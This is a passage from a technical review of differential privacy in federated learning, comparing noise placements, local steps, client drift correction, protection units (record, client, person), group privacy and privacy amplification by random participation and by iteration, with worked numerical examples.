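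With update-level noise, the variance grows with the number of rounds T but doesn't depend on the number of local steps S, because each client clips and adds noise only once per round. The best error is proportional to d·log(1/δ)/(N·ε²), and training reaches it after about N·ε²/(d·log(1/δ)) rounds. Extra local steps don't save rounds here either, but they reduce the effect of the gradient variance v² by a factor of S. The factor n² is missing because the noise hides everything a client holds instead of one record, which is a stronger guarantee.

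Small local steps remove the clipping error from update-level clipping, but they also make the noise larger relative to the update. The size of the noise depends on C, while the length of the update shrinks with the local learning rate γ. One noise term in the bound grows as 1/√γ, so halving γ halves the clipping error but increases this term by 41%. Smaller steps also require more rounds, and the more rounds there are, the more noise each one needs. Li and colleagues conclude that update-level clipping has no overall advantage in the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, even though it can reach any accuracy without noise.

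Their analysis doesn't use secure aggregation, but it is easy to add for update-level noise. Each client then needs √N times less noise for a joint guarantee of ε than for a local guarantee of ε, the same amount as for a local guarantee of √N·ε. Replacing ε with √N·ε in the formula gives an error proportional to d·log(1/δ)/(N²·ε²), which is N times smaller than without secure aggregation and holds for any number of local steps. For per-step noise, this substitution is justified only when S = 1.

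### Client drift and control variates

When clients hold different data, each one's local steps move the model towards one that suits its own data, a problem called client drift. For example, suppose one client's loss is x²/2 and another's is 10(x − 1)²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 10/11 ≈ 0.91. If both clients train until they reach their own best values, they end up at 0 and 1, and the server averages these to 0.5. The next round also ends at 0.5, because each client returns to its own best value.

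DP-SCAFFOLD, by Noble and colleagues, corrects for drift with control variates. Each client i keeps a control variate cᵢ, the average of its recent noisy gradients, and the server keeps the average c of these over all clients. At every local step, the client adds c − cᵢ to its noisy gradient. In the example, the clients' gradients at x = 0.91 are 0.91 and −0.91, which average to zero. The correction makes both gradients zero at that point, so the clients stay there. Each client has to send the change in its control variate along with its model update, which doubles the upload.

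Noble and colleagues proved a bound on the loss that remains after T rounds with per-step noise and convex losses. For both DP-SCAFFOLD and ordinary federated averaging, it contains the privacy term

D·C·√(d·log(Tl/δ)·log(1/δ)) / (ε·n·N),

where D is the distance from the starting model to the best one, l is the fraction of clients that take part in each round, and n is the number of records per client. The number of local steps is absent from this term. With S steps, composition requires √S times as much noise in each step, but averaging over the S steps reduces the noise by √S again.

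The optimisation terms describe the error that would remain without privacy noise. With batches containing a fraction s of a client's records, and v now denoting the spread of single-record gradients, the terms for ordinary federated averaging are

v·D/√(s·n·l·N·S·T) + B²·L·D²/T + G·D·√(1 − l)/√(l·N·T) + D^(4/3)·L^(1/3)·G^(2/3)/T^(2/3),

where G and B limit how much the clients' gradients differ. Extra local steps reduce only the first term. The two terms with G come from differences between the clients, and only more rounds can reduce them. For DP-SCAFFOLD they disappear, which leaves

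v·D/√(s·n·l·N·S·T) + L·D²/(l^(2/3)·T).

Differences between clients can easily be the main source of error. If batches hold 1,000 records, clients take ten steps and 20% of clients join each round, the third term for ordinary federated averaging is about 89·G/v times the first. Even if G is a tenth of v, client differences cause about nine times as much error as gradient noise.

This bound uses the disputed joint accounting for several local steps. Without it, the privacy term is larger but still doesn't depend on S, so extra steps still reduce the optimisation error without raising the privacy term. The proof also assumes that no gradient is longer than C, so the bound doesn't include the clipping error of Li and colleagues.

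Noble and colleagues tested the trade-off on synthetic data with ten classes and very different clients, at ε = 3 towards a third party. Five of the 100 clients took part in each round. For each number of local steps, training ran for as many rounds as the privacy budget allowed. The table shows the results for DP-SCAFFOLD at a noise scale of 10, and the accuracy when the noise was four times as large.

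| Local steps per round | Rounds allowed | Rounds × local steps | Accuracy, noise scale 10 | Accuracy, noise scale 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 542 | 542 | 27% | 21% |
| 5 | 488 | 2,440 | 46% | 35% |
| 10 | 428 | 4,280 | 44% | 37% |
| 20 | 324 | 6,480 | 43% | 33% |
| 40 | 72 | 2,880 | 22% | 15% |

A few local steps help a great deal, but with forty the budget runs out after 72 rounds. The optimum depends heavily on the accountant, though. Raising the noise scale from 10 to 160 increased the number of rounds the budget allowed by less than 1% with one local step and by about 20% with forty. Under plain composition of Gaussian mechanisms, 16 times the noise should allow 256 times as many rounds. The accountant's formula therefore seems far from tight in this range, and a tighter one could favour different settings.

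### Experiments with joint noise over several steps

Before Heikkilä's theorem, Hu, Guo and Gong (2021) combined noisy local steps with secure aggregation in *Concentrated Differentially Private Federated Learning With Performance Analysis*. Each client adds noise at every step and uses pairwise masks to hide its local model. Hu and colleagues calculate the privacy loss of one client's whole round and divide it by the number of participating clients, so when clients take several local steps, the guarantee has the same gap as the theorems of Noble and colleagues and Heikkilä.

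Their convergence analysis doesn't depend on the accounting, because it takes the noise as given. For per-step noise with standard deviation s in each coordinate and r participating clients, the noise adds two terms to the bound on the average squared gradient:

γ·L·d·s²/(2r) + (S − 1)(2S − 1)·γ²·L²·d·s²·(r + 1)/(3r).

The first term is the noise that reaches the average model directly, and more clients reduce it. The second term comes from gradients that clients compute at noisy local models. For a fixed s, adding clients hardly reduces this term, because (r + 1)/r never falls below 1. The term is zero for one local step, but its factor (S − 1)(2S − 1) is 171 for ten steps and 3,081 for forty. This growth is partly an artefact of the proof, which adds the noise from different steps as if it all pointed in the same direction. Independent noise vectors partly cancel, so the squared distance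 that noise alone moves a client's model grows in proportion to the number of steps, not its square.

In their experiments, 16 clients shared the Adult census records, with 10 taking part per round, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. At ε = 10, a logistic regression with ten local steps was more accurate after 20 rounds than one with a single step, and a small neural network with five steps was more accurate than its single-step version after 50 rounds. But their formulas assign about as much privacy loss to a client's full pass through its data as to the baseline's single step. They leave out the privacy the baseline gains because a record is usually not in its random batch. The experiment therefore favours several steps, even setting aside the question of joint accounting. When Hu and colleagues kept the noise fixed instead of ε, more local steps made the loss fall faster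 at first but left it higher in the end.

Heikkilä ran a more careful comparison on three datasets. On each, clients took either one local step or one local epoch per round, with the same privacy target and number of rounds.

| Task | Clients | Model | Steps in one epoch | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, small images of clothing | 10, similar data | Small convolutional network | About 11 | About 16 points |
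| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 10, similar data | Linear classifier on features from a pre-trained network | About 19 | About 4 points |
| ACS Income, US census records | 51, one per state or territory | Linear classifier | About 20 | About 4 points |

Heikkilä reports the first gain as 16 points, or 23%, which implies that accuracy rose from about 70% with one step to 86% with an epoch. On CIFAR-10, clients that took one step needed roughly ten times as many rounds to match those that trained for an epoch. The gain on the census data is notable because the regions differ in size and population, so drift could have cancelled it.

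Heikkilä tuned the settings separately for each method, with 50 runs per configuration, and averaged five final runs. As is common in this field, ε does not include the privacy loss from tuning. The noise was integer-valued so that a secure aggregation protocol could handle it, but the experiments assumed such a protocol rather than running one.

The main weakness is that the ε of the one-epoch runs relies on the disputed theorem, though the ε of the one-step runs is valid. With normal noise and full batches, the safe joint bound from the previous section would require about 3 times as much noise in the two experiments with ten clients and about 7 times as much on the census data. These factors may differ somewhat for the random batches Heikkilä used. Nobody has repeated the experiments with that much noise, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain.

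The two linear classifiers have smooth losses. For such models, a proof that uses smoothness might justify much less noise than the safe bound requires, as the previous section's rough estimate suggests.

### Why theory and experiment disagree

Heikkilä points out that these results contradict existing theory. Neither the 2024 convergence bound by Malekmohammadi and colleagues nor the analysis by Li and colleagues shows a benefit from extra local steps with per-step noise. There are at least three reasons for the disagreement.

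One is the accounting. Heikkilä's noise multipliers for separately trained models at ε = 5 were 0.69 for one step and 0.90 for about ten. The table uses them for a rough comparison of the total movement with the noise in any one direction, in units of C. It assumes that ten clients' clipped gradient sums all have length 1 and point the same way at every step.

| One round at ε = 5 | Movement | Noise | Ratio |
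|---|---|---|---|
| One step, joint accounting | 10 | 0.69 | 14.5 |
| Ten steps, joint accounting (disputed) | 100 | 2.85 | 35 |
| Ten steps, each client charged at its own noise | 100 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

Ten steps give a signal 2.4 times as clear as one step does under the disputed accounting, but about a quarter less clear than one step under valid accounting. For 51 clients, it would be only a third as clear. The safe joint bound would improve the last row slightly.

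The number of rounds matters too. The theory describes long training, where the noise variance has to grow in proportion to the number of steps. Ten times as many steps then need 3.2 times as much noise per step, and even the disputed accounting gives no clearer signal than a single step. In a single round at ε = 5, the same increase in steps raises the noise multiplier by only 30%. The experiments are far from the long-run case. With ten clients, 5,000 records each, 25,000 parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 870 rounds before constant factors, while Heikkilä trained the Fashion-MNIST network for 20. When training stops this early, the model's lack of progress is a bigger obstacle than noise.

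The learning rate also matters. Li and colleagues' bound for per-step clipping requires the learning rate γ to be at most 1/(14LS), so a client that takes ten times as many steps must make each one ten times smaller. In theory, S local steps therefore take the model no further than one large step. In practice, a single step ten times as long may overshoot, while ten ordinary steps can follow the curve of the loss. Heikkilä tuned the learning rates freely, so local training could have this advantage.

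Recent convergence results fit this explanation. In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) analyse per-step noise when each client sets its own ε and no secure aggregation hides the updates. Each client's noise variance grows in proportion to its number of rounds times its local steps. For non-convex losses, one part of their error bound falls as the total number of steps grows, while another part, due to noise, eventually rises. Taking sixteen times as many steps roughly halves the first part and doubles the second, so the bound can fall at first and then rise, much as accuracy rose and then fell in Noble and colleagues' table.

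In this bound, ten rounds of ten local steps count the same as a hundred rounds of one step, so local steps save communication until the noise dominates the bound. But Xu and colleagues assume a fixed limit on how much the clients' drift changes the average gradient. That limit doesn't grow with the number of local steps, so the analysis leaves out the main drawback of long local training.

They also use the bound to choose clients. The server picks clients with large datasets and a high ε more often, since their updates contain less noise. When clients had similar data and values of ε between 0 and 1, this raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 28% to 69%. Secure aggregation with a joint guarantee would reduce the need for this selection, because only the total noise would matter.

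*First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) proves that private training with several local steps converges under realistic assumptions, without requiring bounded gradients or bounded differences between clients. Its error bound is inversely proportional to the eighth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds. Taking more than one local step adds a term to the bound, so the result gives no reason to prefer several local steps to one.

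Another way to reduce the noise that extra steps require is to show that they leak less than composition suggests. Chen, Liang and Tu (2026) prove in *When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning* that, for smooth losses, the privacy loss can approach a constant instead of growing with every iteration. If a similar bound held for local steps under secure aggregation, the noise would no longer have to grow with S, and the calculations behind the "no gain" results would change.

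### Choosing a placement

Update-level noise works when there are many clients. If a model has 10,000 parameters, the clipping norm is 1 and the total noise has a standard deviation of 5 per coordinate, the noise vector in the sum has a length of about 5 × √10,000 = 500. Ten clients' clipped updates add up to a length of at most 10, so the noise would overwhelm them. With 10,000 clients, the sum can be as long as 10,000. Keyboard training on phones suits this approach because thousands of clients take part in each round, each client holds little data, and communication is slow. Each phone can train for any number of steps under one fixed noise level, and the joint guarantee still holds.

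With ten hospitals or banks, per-record clipping makes better use of the data. If each trains on a batch of 500 records, the clipped gradients from all ten can add up to a length of 5,000, against the same noise of 500. If the network can handle frequent rounds, one local step with joint noise is the best of the options that have a full proof. It requires more communication and more runs of the secure aggregation protocol.

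Clients with spare computing power can also use larger batches for that one step, which doesn't affect the joint guarantee as long as the privacy accounting includes the sampling rate. But larger batches don't always help. For one step per round on Fashion-MNIST, Heikkilä tuned the batch size over a range of 64 to 512 and chose 128.

Per-step noise with several local steps makes sense when there are few clients and few rounds, or when clients want protection against a server that sees their individual updates. Each client should set its noise as if nobody else added any. Over a long training run, this makes the signal about √N times weaker for N clients than one local step with joint noise would, which is 1.7 times for three hospitals and 10 times for 100. If the hospitals' patients differ a lot, control variates can reduce the drift caused by the local steps.

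## Is the thing protected a record, a client or a person?

Per-step noise hides single records, while update-level noise hides a whole client. ε measures only how well the noise hides one unit, whether a record or a client, so two systems with the same ε can give very different protection.

This section uses two examples: a consortium of ten hospitals, each with records on thousands of patients, and a keyboard model trained on thousands of phones, each with one person's messages. A client is a hospital in the first example and, roughly, a person in the second.

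### Neighbouring datasets decide what ε covers

The protected unit is whatever two neighbouring datasets differ in.

| Unit | Difference between neighbours | What this hides in the consortium | What this hides on the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One record at one client | One scan or test result | One message |
| Client | One client with all its records | Whether a whole hospital took part | Everything typed on one phone |
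| Person | All of one person's records, at every client | Everything the hospitals hold on one patient | Everything one person typed, on any device |

Papers don't name these units consistently. "User-level" usually means client-level in work on phones, as in *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025), where neighbouring datasets differ by all the samples of one user. In *ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), it means person-level. *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Marathe, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) calls the person-level unit a "subject". Whatever name a paper uses, its definition of neighbouring datasets determines which unit ε refers to.

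On phones, client-level protection comes close to person-level protection, though someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two clients. For hospitals, it mostly hides whether a hospital took part, which is often public. It also reduces accuracy when few clients take part in each round. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) has only five clients per round and uses record-level protection because client-level noise would give an unusably large ε "regardless of the noise scale". That claim is overstated, because enough noise always lowers ε, but so much noise would overwhelm the five updates.

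*Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) also uses record-level protection for hospitals, banks and schools. It requires everything an organisation sends to satisfy the local guarantee at that level.

### What each kind of clipping protects

The unit follows from what the clients clip:

- **Records.** Clipping each record's gradient, as DP-SGD does, gives record-level protection. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-DP*, use this method and point out that it doesn't hide whether a client took part.
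- **Updates.** Clipping each finished update gives client-level protection, which also covers every record inside the client, though with up to twice the μ, as calculated earlier.
- **People.** If a client groups its records by person and clips each person's combined contribution, the noise hides everything that client holds on the person. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) describes such a version of DP-SGD, which samples people instead of records.

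The unit of protection depends on clipping, which determines the change that the noise has to hide. Secure aggregation determines only whether an observer sees a single noisy update or the noisy sum. If a consortium adds secure aggregation to per-record clipping, each record gets a smaller μ, but the guarantee is still record-level.

### From one record to a thousand

Suppose a client holds 1,000 records and the settings match the earlier example, with C = 1 and total noise of 5. After one full-batch step, each record has μ = 0.2 against someone who sees only the sum.

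If all 1,000 clipped gradients point the same way, removing the whole client moves the sum by 1,000 instead of 1, while the noise is still 5, so μ for the whole client is 1,000/5 = 200. Dong and colleagues prove the general rule, known as group privacy, that a μ-GDP algorithm is kμ-GDP for any group of k records. This bound cannot be improved in general.

| Records removed | μ | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Chance of detection at 5% false alarms |
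|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 7% |
| 5 | 1 | 4.4 | 26% |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 64% |
| 15 | 3 | 17 | 91% |
| 30 | 6 | 43 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 200 | About 21,000 | Practically 100% |

Dong and colleagues call μ = 3 "basically non-private", and a group of 15 records reaches that level in one round. After 25 such rounds, each record has μ = 1, so a group of three records reaches it.

The rule for (ε, δ) becomes useless in a more literal sense. If the group's records leave the dataset one at a time, each removal multiplies the probability bound by e^ε and adds another δ. After k removals, ε has become kε and δ has become

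δ·(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

*Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) uses this rule after limiting each user to k records. With ε = 0.73 and δ = 0.00001, the resulting δ first exceeds 1 at k = 16. Every algorithm satisfies the inequality once δ exceeds 1, even one that publishes the data. The exact Gaussian calculation still gives an ε of about 18 for 16 records.

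To give the whole client μ = 0.2 through group privacy, the total noise would have to be 5,000. Relative to the largest possible sum, this is the same amount of noise as clipping updates requires. With 100 such clients, the clipped gradients can add up to a length of 100,000, which is 20 times the noise, and 100 clipped updates can add up to 100, which is also 20 times their noise of 5. With either method, protecting a client takes more noise relative to the sum than protecting a record, because the noise has to hide a thousand times as much data.

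Random batches make a group's guarantee harder to calculate, because the number of the group's records in a batch varies from step to step. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, computes the guarantee from the distribution of that number. For 2,000 steps with 1% sampling, the resulting ε grows almost in proportion to the group size, even near ε = 50. The ε from the standard conversion grows exponentially, and with a noise multiplier of 1, Google's TensorFlow Privacy software returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records.

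Kato and colleagues give a more drastic example, with 100,000 steps, 1% sampling and a noise multiplier of 5. Their ε is 2.85 for one record, 2,100 for 32 records and 11,400 for 64. Much of this growth comes from a loose conversion. The central limit approximation of Dong and colleagues gives a μ of about 0.64 for one record and about 20 for 32 records. The latter corresponds to an ε of roughly 300, which is still too large to protect anyone.

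Group privacy is also a stronger guarantee than most systems need. According to *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024), it protects any m records, whoever they belong to, whereas person-level protection only has to cover the records of one person.

### One patient at three hospitals

The earlier proofs assume that each record belongs to one client. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (Behnia, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly, with neighbouring datasets that differ in one record at one client and are identical at every other client. The assumption fails for a patient who has visited three hospitals, even if no two of her records are the same.

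Suppose three of the 100 clients each hold one of Alice's records. Removing her data can now move the sum by 3 while the noise stays at 5, so μ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. For someone who sees the three updates separately, each update has μ = 2, and composing them gives √3 × 2 ≈ 3.5.

| What the observer sees | μ with one record at one client | μ with one record at each of three clients | ε with three clients |
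|---|---|---|---|
| The sum, one round | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| The sums, 25 rounds | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| Every update, one round | 2 | 3.5 | 20 |

When three clients hold Alice's data, μ triples for the sum, because her three shifts can all point in the same direction. For the separate updates, μ grows only by a factor of √3, because they compose like separate releases. The sum is still far safer than the separate updates, but the overlap weakens its guarantee as much as running nine times as many rounds would.

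In this example, the accountant would give μ = 1 after 25 rounds, but Alice's μ would be 3. No hospital could detect the error from its own records. Clipping whole updates doesn't fix this. Removing Alice's data can change three clipped updates by up to 2C each, so μ for one round could reach 1.2, compared with 0.4 if all her data were at one client.

Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured the risk empirically. They trained a classifier on FEMNIST, a dataset of characters handwritten by many people, and spread each writer's samples across several clients. The attacker had samples of a writer's handwriting, not necessarily those used in training, and guessed that the writer had contributed if the model's loss on them was low. The attack reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect)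 of 0.8 when the attacker knew the membership of only five people. People were about as exposed under federated training as when all the data was pooled, and more exposed than when each client trained its own model. The attack uses only the global model's predictions, so secure aggregation would not have stopped it.

Identifying an unknown person is harder than checking for a known one. In *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, Liu and Li (2026) study organisations that each publish one noisy bit about a person, without coordinating. To pick that person out of a population of n, an attacker needs about (ln n)/I organisations, where I is the information each published bit gives about the person. At ε = 1, I is about 0.11, so finding one person in a million takes roughly 125 organisations. Few consortia are that large, but an attacker who already has a patient's name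 needs far less information to check for that patient.

### Protecting a person across organisations

Marathe and colleagues had each client enforce person-level protection separately. One of their methods applies group privacy to the records a person has in a batch, and the other averages each person's gradients within the batch. Privacy losses at different clients still compose, so a person with records at three clients uses up as much of the privacy budget as a person at one client would over three times as many training rounds. On FEMNIST, accuracy was 15% lower than with record-level protection for the group method and 22% lower for averaging. On a text-prediction task based on Shakespeare, accuracy was 18% lower for the group method and much lower still for averaging.

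*Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) tests the averaging method as a defence. The method resisted attacks better than record-level noise did, but the model's accuracy fell close to random guessing.

Kato and colleagues avoid composing across clients by dividing one clipping allowance among them:

1. Each client trains a separate copy of the global model for each person, using only that person's records.
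2. It clips each of these updates to length C and multiplies it by a weight. A person's weights at all clients add up to 1.
3. It adds up the weighted updates, adds a noise share of σC/√N, and sends the result through secure aggregation.

If Alice has a weight of 1/3 at each of three hospitals, she can move the sum by up to C/3 through each and by up to C in total. Her μ per round is 1/σ, however many records she has. The number of local steps doesn't matter, because nobody else's update in that round depends on her data, so the gap in the joint guarantee for per-step noise doesn't arise here.

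This method requires one local training run per person, and a model trained on one person's few records fits the peculiarities of those records. In tests with four to six clients, the method was more accurate than a baseline that clips each client's whole update and scales the noise to the number of clients. The baseline also adds only half the noise it needs, because Kato and colleagues assume a change of at most C per client, when the worst case is 2C.

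Methods based on group privacy were sometimes more accurate but usually had a far larger ε. They were the better choice when people had only one or two records each and the local datasets were large. On handwritten digits, the per-person method converged poorly with 100 people who each had at most two kinds of digit, but it converged much better with 10,000.

Equal weights also waste much of the allowance. With 50 clients, a person with records at only one of them contributes with a weight of 1/50. Kato and colleagues got faster convergence by setting the weights in proportion to the number of records each client holds on the person, and designed an encrypted protocol that keeps these numbers secret. The protocol's running time grows linearly with the number of people and parameters, and Kato and colleagues leave networks with millions of parameters to future work.

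The method also requires the clients to know which records belong to the same person. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) includes an optional step for this. The hospitals use a shared secret key to turn their patients' identifiers into Bloom filters, which are bit patterns that stay similar when the identifiers are similar. The server compares the patterns, picks a representative record for each match and tells the hospitals which one to use.

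If matching worked perfectly, each person would belong to one client again and the ordinary proofs would apply. A missed match would leave Alice's records at two hospitals without anyone knowing. The server also learns which encoded records match, and the noise added in training doesn't hide that. Rajabi and Toorani did not test the matching because their brain-recording data contains no identifiers to link. They also ran their experiments without privacy noise.

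Some records belong to several people at once, such as an email between two colleagues. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) handles this by training on a subset in which each person appears in only a limited number of records. A larger subset reduces the relative effect of the noise, but preferring records that involve fewer people can bias the model. In tests on a synthetic task and a transformer, a simple greedy method for choosing the subset did about as well as more elaborate methods in most settings. These tests used a single dataset, so a consortium would also have to enforce the limit across hospitals that can't see one another's records.

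## Is the final model better protected than the intermediate ones?

Training produces a new global model every round, and most users receive only the last one. The standard accounting gives the same privacy bound for someone who has only that model as for someone who has collected every version, though the first might be expected to learn less. Researchers can improve on this bound only for certain kinds of loss. Hiding from the server which clients took part, or using noise that later rounds partly cancel, can make a bigger difference.

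### One bound for every global model

In the running example of 100 clients with one local step per round, each record has a privacy guarantee of μ = 0.2·√T after T rounds, so μ is 1 after 25 rounds, 2 after 100 and 3 after 225. This guarantee covers every sum and every global model together, so it also holds against someone who sees only the final model.

By this count, the final model has the weakest guarantee. The model after round 10 depends only on the first ten sums, so it has μ = 0.63, while the final model, after round 25, has μ = 1.

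Under secure aggregation, the server still sees every intermediate model because it computes them from the summed updates. Anyone who has two successive models can work out the summed update that turned one into the other, so an outsider who downloads every global model learns the same things about the data as the server.

| Observer | What they see over 25 rounds | μ for one record |
|---|---|---|
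| Server without secure aggregation | Every noisy update | 10 |
| Server with secure aggregation | Every sum, and so every global model | 1 |
| Outsider who collects every global model | Every global model, and so every sum | 1 |
| Another client | The same, plus its own noise shares | 1.005 |
| Outsider with only the final model | One model | At most 1 |

The other client can learn slightly more than the server because it can subtract its own noise from each sum. Noble and colleagues note that their guarantee for the final model also holds if someone observes every intermediate global model, because their proof uses composition. Taking several noisy local steps increases the privacy loss in each round, as described earlier, but doesn't change how the losses add up across rounds.

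A client also loses no privacy in a round it skips. Behnia and colleagues prove this for clients that rely on their own noise. The server's models depend on a client's data only through the updates that client has already sent, so its privacy loss is the total over those updates. Behnia and colleagues argue that accountants designed for centralised training can misstate this loss because they don't track which rounds the client joined. The same reasoning applies to joint noise if the accountant uses the total noise in each round the client joined.

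### Who knows which clients took part

When the server picks clients at random, an observer who doesn't know the selection can't be sure that Alice's client took part. This uncertainty lowers the privacy loss, as secret random batches do in DP-SGD.

Suppose 500 phones are available and 100 of them join each round, for 500 rounds. Each phone clips its finished update to length 1, and the noise in the sum is 5, so a round costs a phone μ = 0.2 if it takes part. A typical phone joins about 100 rounds. There are three ways to count its loss:

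| Accounting | μ for one phone |
|---|---|
| Charge it for all 500 rounds | 4.5 |
| Charge it for the 100 rounds it joined | 2 |
| Credit an observer's ignorance of who joined | 0.9 |

The last figure uses the central limit approximation of Dong and colleagues. It doesn't apply to a server that selected the phones itself or that can see which phones sent a message, so the server's figure is 2.

The server's knowledge of who took part also accounts for much of the gap between Noble and colleagues' two guarantees. With 100 clients, 20 of them joining each round, their ε towards the server was about 22 times their ε towards a third party, and δ was three times as large. The ratio between the two ε values is √(M/l), where M is the number of clients and l is the fraction that joins each round. It is the product of a factor of 4.5, because the server sees individual updates, and a factor of 5,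 because it knows who took part. With one local step, secure aggregation removes the factor of 4.5 but not the factor of 5.

The factor of 5 is higher than necessary because Noble and colleagues count every round against every client when they calculate the server's figure, although a client joins only one round in five. Counting only the rounds a client joined reduces the factor to about √5, or 2.2.

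Their third-party figure, by contrast, may overstate the protection. They protect single records but reduce ε by the full factor l for the random choice of clients. A hospital that joins a round adds the gradients of all its records to the sum, not only Alice's, and as calculated earlier, 1,000 records can move the sum by 1,000 against a noise of 5. An attacker who knows the hospital's other records can then tell from the sum whether the hospital took part. The outsider then knows what the server knows, so the right factor is √l instead of l.

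Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*, worked out how much protection remains in between. In their scheme, each client independently decides at random whether to join a round, and a client that joins draws a random batch from its records. A trusted server adds the noise, and the guarantee protects a single record against everyone else.

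The result depends on how many records a client contributes when it joins. In the calculation, a tenth of the clients join, each uses a tenth of its records, and the noise equals the clipping norm. With up to 10 records per client, the guarantee is close to the one for random batches from a single pooled dataset. With 100 records per client, it is almost the same as if the scheme published the list of participants.

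They then computed the noise needed for ε = 0.015 and δ = 0.000001 in a single round, for two ways of distributing about 700,000 images of handwritten characters. Both use about 70 images per round.

| | 23,264 clients with 30 images each | 697 clients with 1,000 images each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a client joins | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that a joining client uses a given image | 10% | 0.1% |
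| Noise if nobody knows who joined | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| Noise if everyone knows who joined | 7.65 | 0.87 |
| Noise if only the random choice of images counts | 22.4 | 1.10 |

With many small clients, training requires seven times as much noise if the participants are known. With fewer and larger clients, it requires only about a third more, because most of the uncertainty comes from which images a client uses, and the server doesn't know that either way. Even when everyone knows who joined, counting the rounds a client skips reduces the noise needed with many small clients by a factor of about three.

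If the clients don't trust the server, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz suggest that those who sit out a round still send a message containing only noise, so that the server can't tell who took part. The clients must then add the noise themselves, which lowers accuracy. Secure aggregation would suit this idea well, because masking would hide which messages contain only noise, and the idle clients' noise shares would count towards the joint total. But every available phone would have to upload a full-length vector in every round, which gives up most of the bandwidth that sampling clients is supposed to save.

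Girgis, Data and colleagues (2020) take another approach in *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning*, combining random selection of clients with a shuffler that removes the senders' identities before the server sees the messages. They acknowledge in a footnote that their random selection is an abstraction, since real systems choose phones by availability, energy use and time of day. A phone that is always charging at 2 a.m. may take part far more often than the assumed probability implies, which would invalidate any reduction in ε that relies on that probability.

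### Publishing only the final model

Someone who downloads the finished model but took no part in training doesn't see the intermediate models. This may give participants' data more protection, because later training steps may blur what earlier ones revealed. Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by iteration.

A small example shows when this happens. As in the earlier counterexample, the model has a parameter u, and Alice's record has loss −u, so it pushes u up by γ every round, where γ is the learning rate applied to the sum. The other records have quadratic losses that together pull u a tenth of the way back to zero each round, and clipping doesn't change their gradients. The noise in the sum has standard deviation 5, so each round adds noise with standard deviation 5γ to u.

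After many rounds, Alice's pushes add up to γ·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10γ, because the pull in each round removes a tenth of what earlier rounds left. Each round's noise fades in the same way, so the total noise settles at a standard deviation of 5γ/√(1 − 0.81) ≈ 11.5γ. For someone who sees only the final model, μ is therefore 10/11.5 = 0.87, however long training lasts. Someone who sees every model can undo the pull at each round and recover every noisy sum, so μ keeps growing for them.

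| Rounds | μ if every global model is visible | μ if only the final model is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 6.32 | 0.87 |

If a fraction c of u's value survives each round, the limit for a clipping norm C and noise s is

μ = (C/s)·√((1 + c)/(1 − c)).

The limit improves on composition only in runs longer than (1 + c)/(1 − c) rounds, which is 19 rounds at c = 0.9 and 199 at c = 0.99. When the loss is weakly curved, hiding the intermediate models therefore does little to improve the guarantee unless the run is long.

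General proofs for convex losses also give bounds that stop growing as the number of rounds increases, provided the loss is strongly convex or training keeps the model within a bounded region. Convexity alone is not enough. If no other record affects u in the example, then after T rounds Alice's pushes add up to Tγ and the noise adds up to 5γ·√T. Their ratio is 0.2·√T, the same as for someone who sees every model.

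With random batches, the final model is only slightly better protected than the full sequence of models when the noise is large. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, training takes 10,000 steps with 1% batches and noise of four times the clipping norm. Alice's record is in about 100 batches and raises u by about 100 units, against noise of 4 × √10,000 = 400 units, so μ is 0.25 for the final model. The central limit approximation gives 0.254 for all 10,000 models together. The gap widens with less noise, and when the noise equals the clipping norm, μ is 1.0 for the final model and 1.3 for all the models.

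*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as the whole sequence of models, so hiding the intermediate models can't improve a privacy bound that covers all non-convex losses. A neural network trained on real data may well leak less than this worst case. But claiming a smaller (ε, δ) for the final model requires proving something about the loss, such as how strongly it curves, and nobody can usually do that for a deep network.

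In federated learning, the gain would also apply to few observers, because the server and the clients must see the intermediate models. The server applies each sum itself, and every client needs the current global model to compute its update. Within a round, however, the clients' local models stay hidden, and Li, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* that this is closely related to amplification by iteration.

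They use the effect in a system without a server. The model moves at random from one user to another, each user takes several noisy steps on it, and a user sees only the versions that reach them. The analysis counts two sources of privacy: the steps a user cannot see and the time the model spends with other users. Its ε values were consistently smaller than those from earlier analyses based on Rényi differential privacy. With a central server and secure aggregation, each client gets the model straight from the server, so the second source of privacy is missing.

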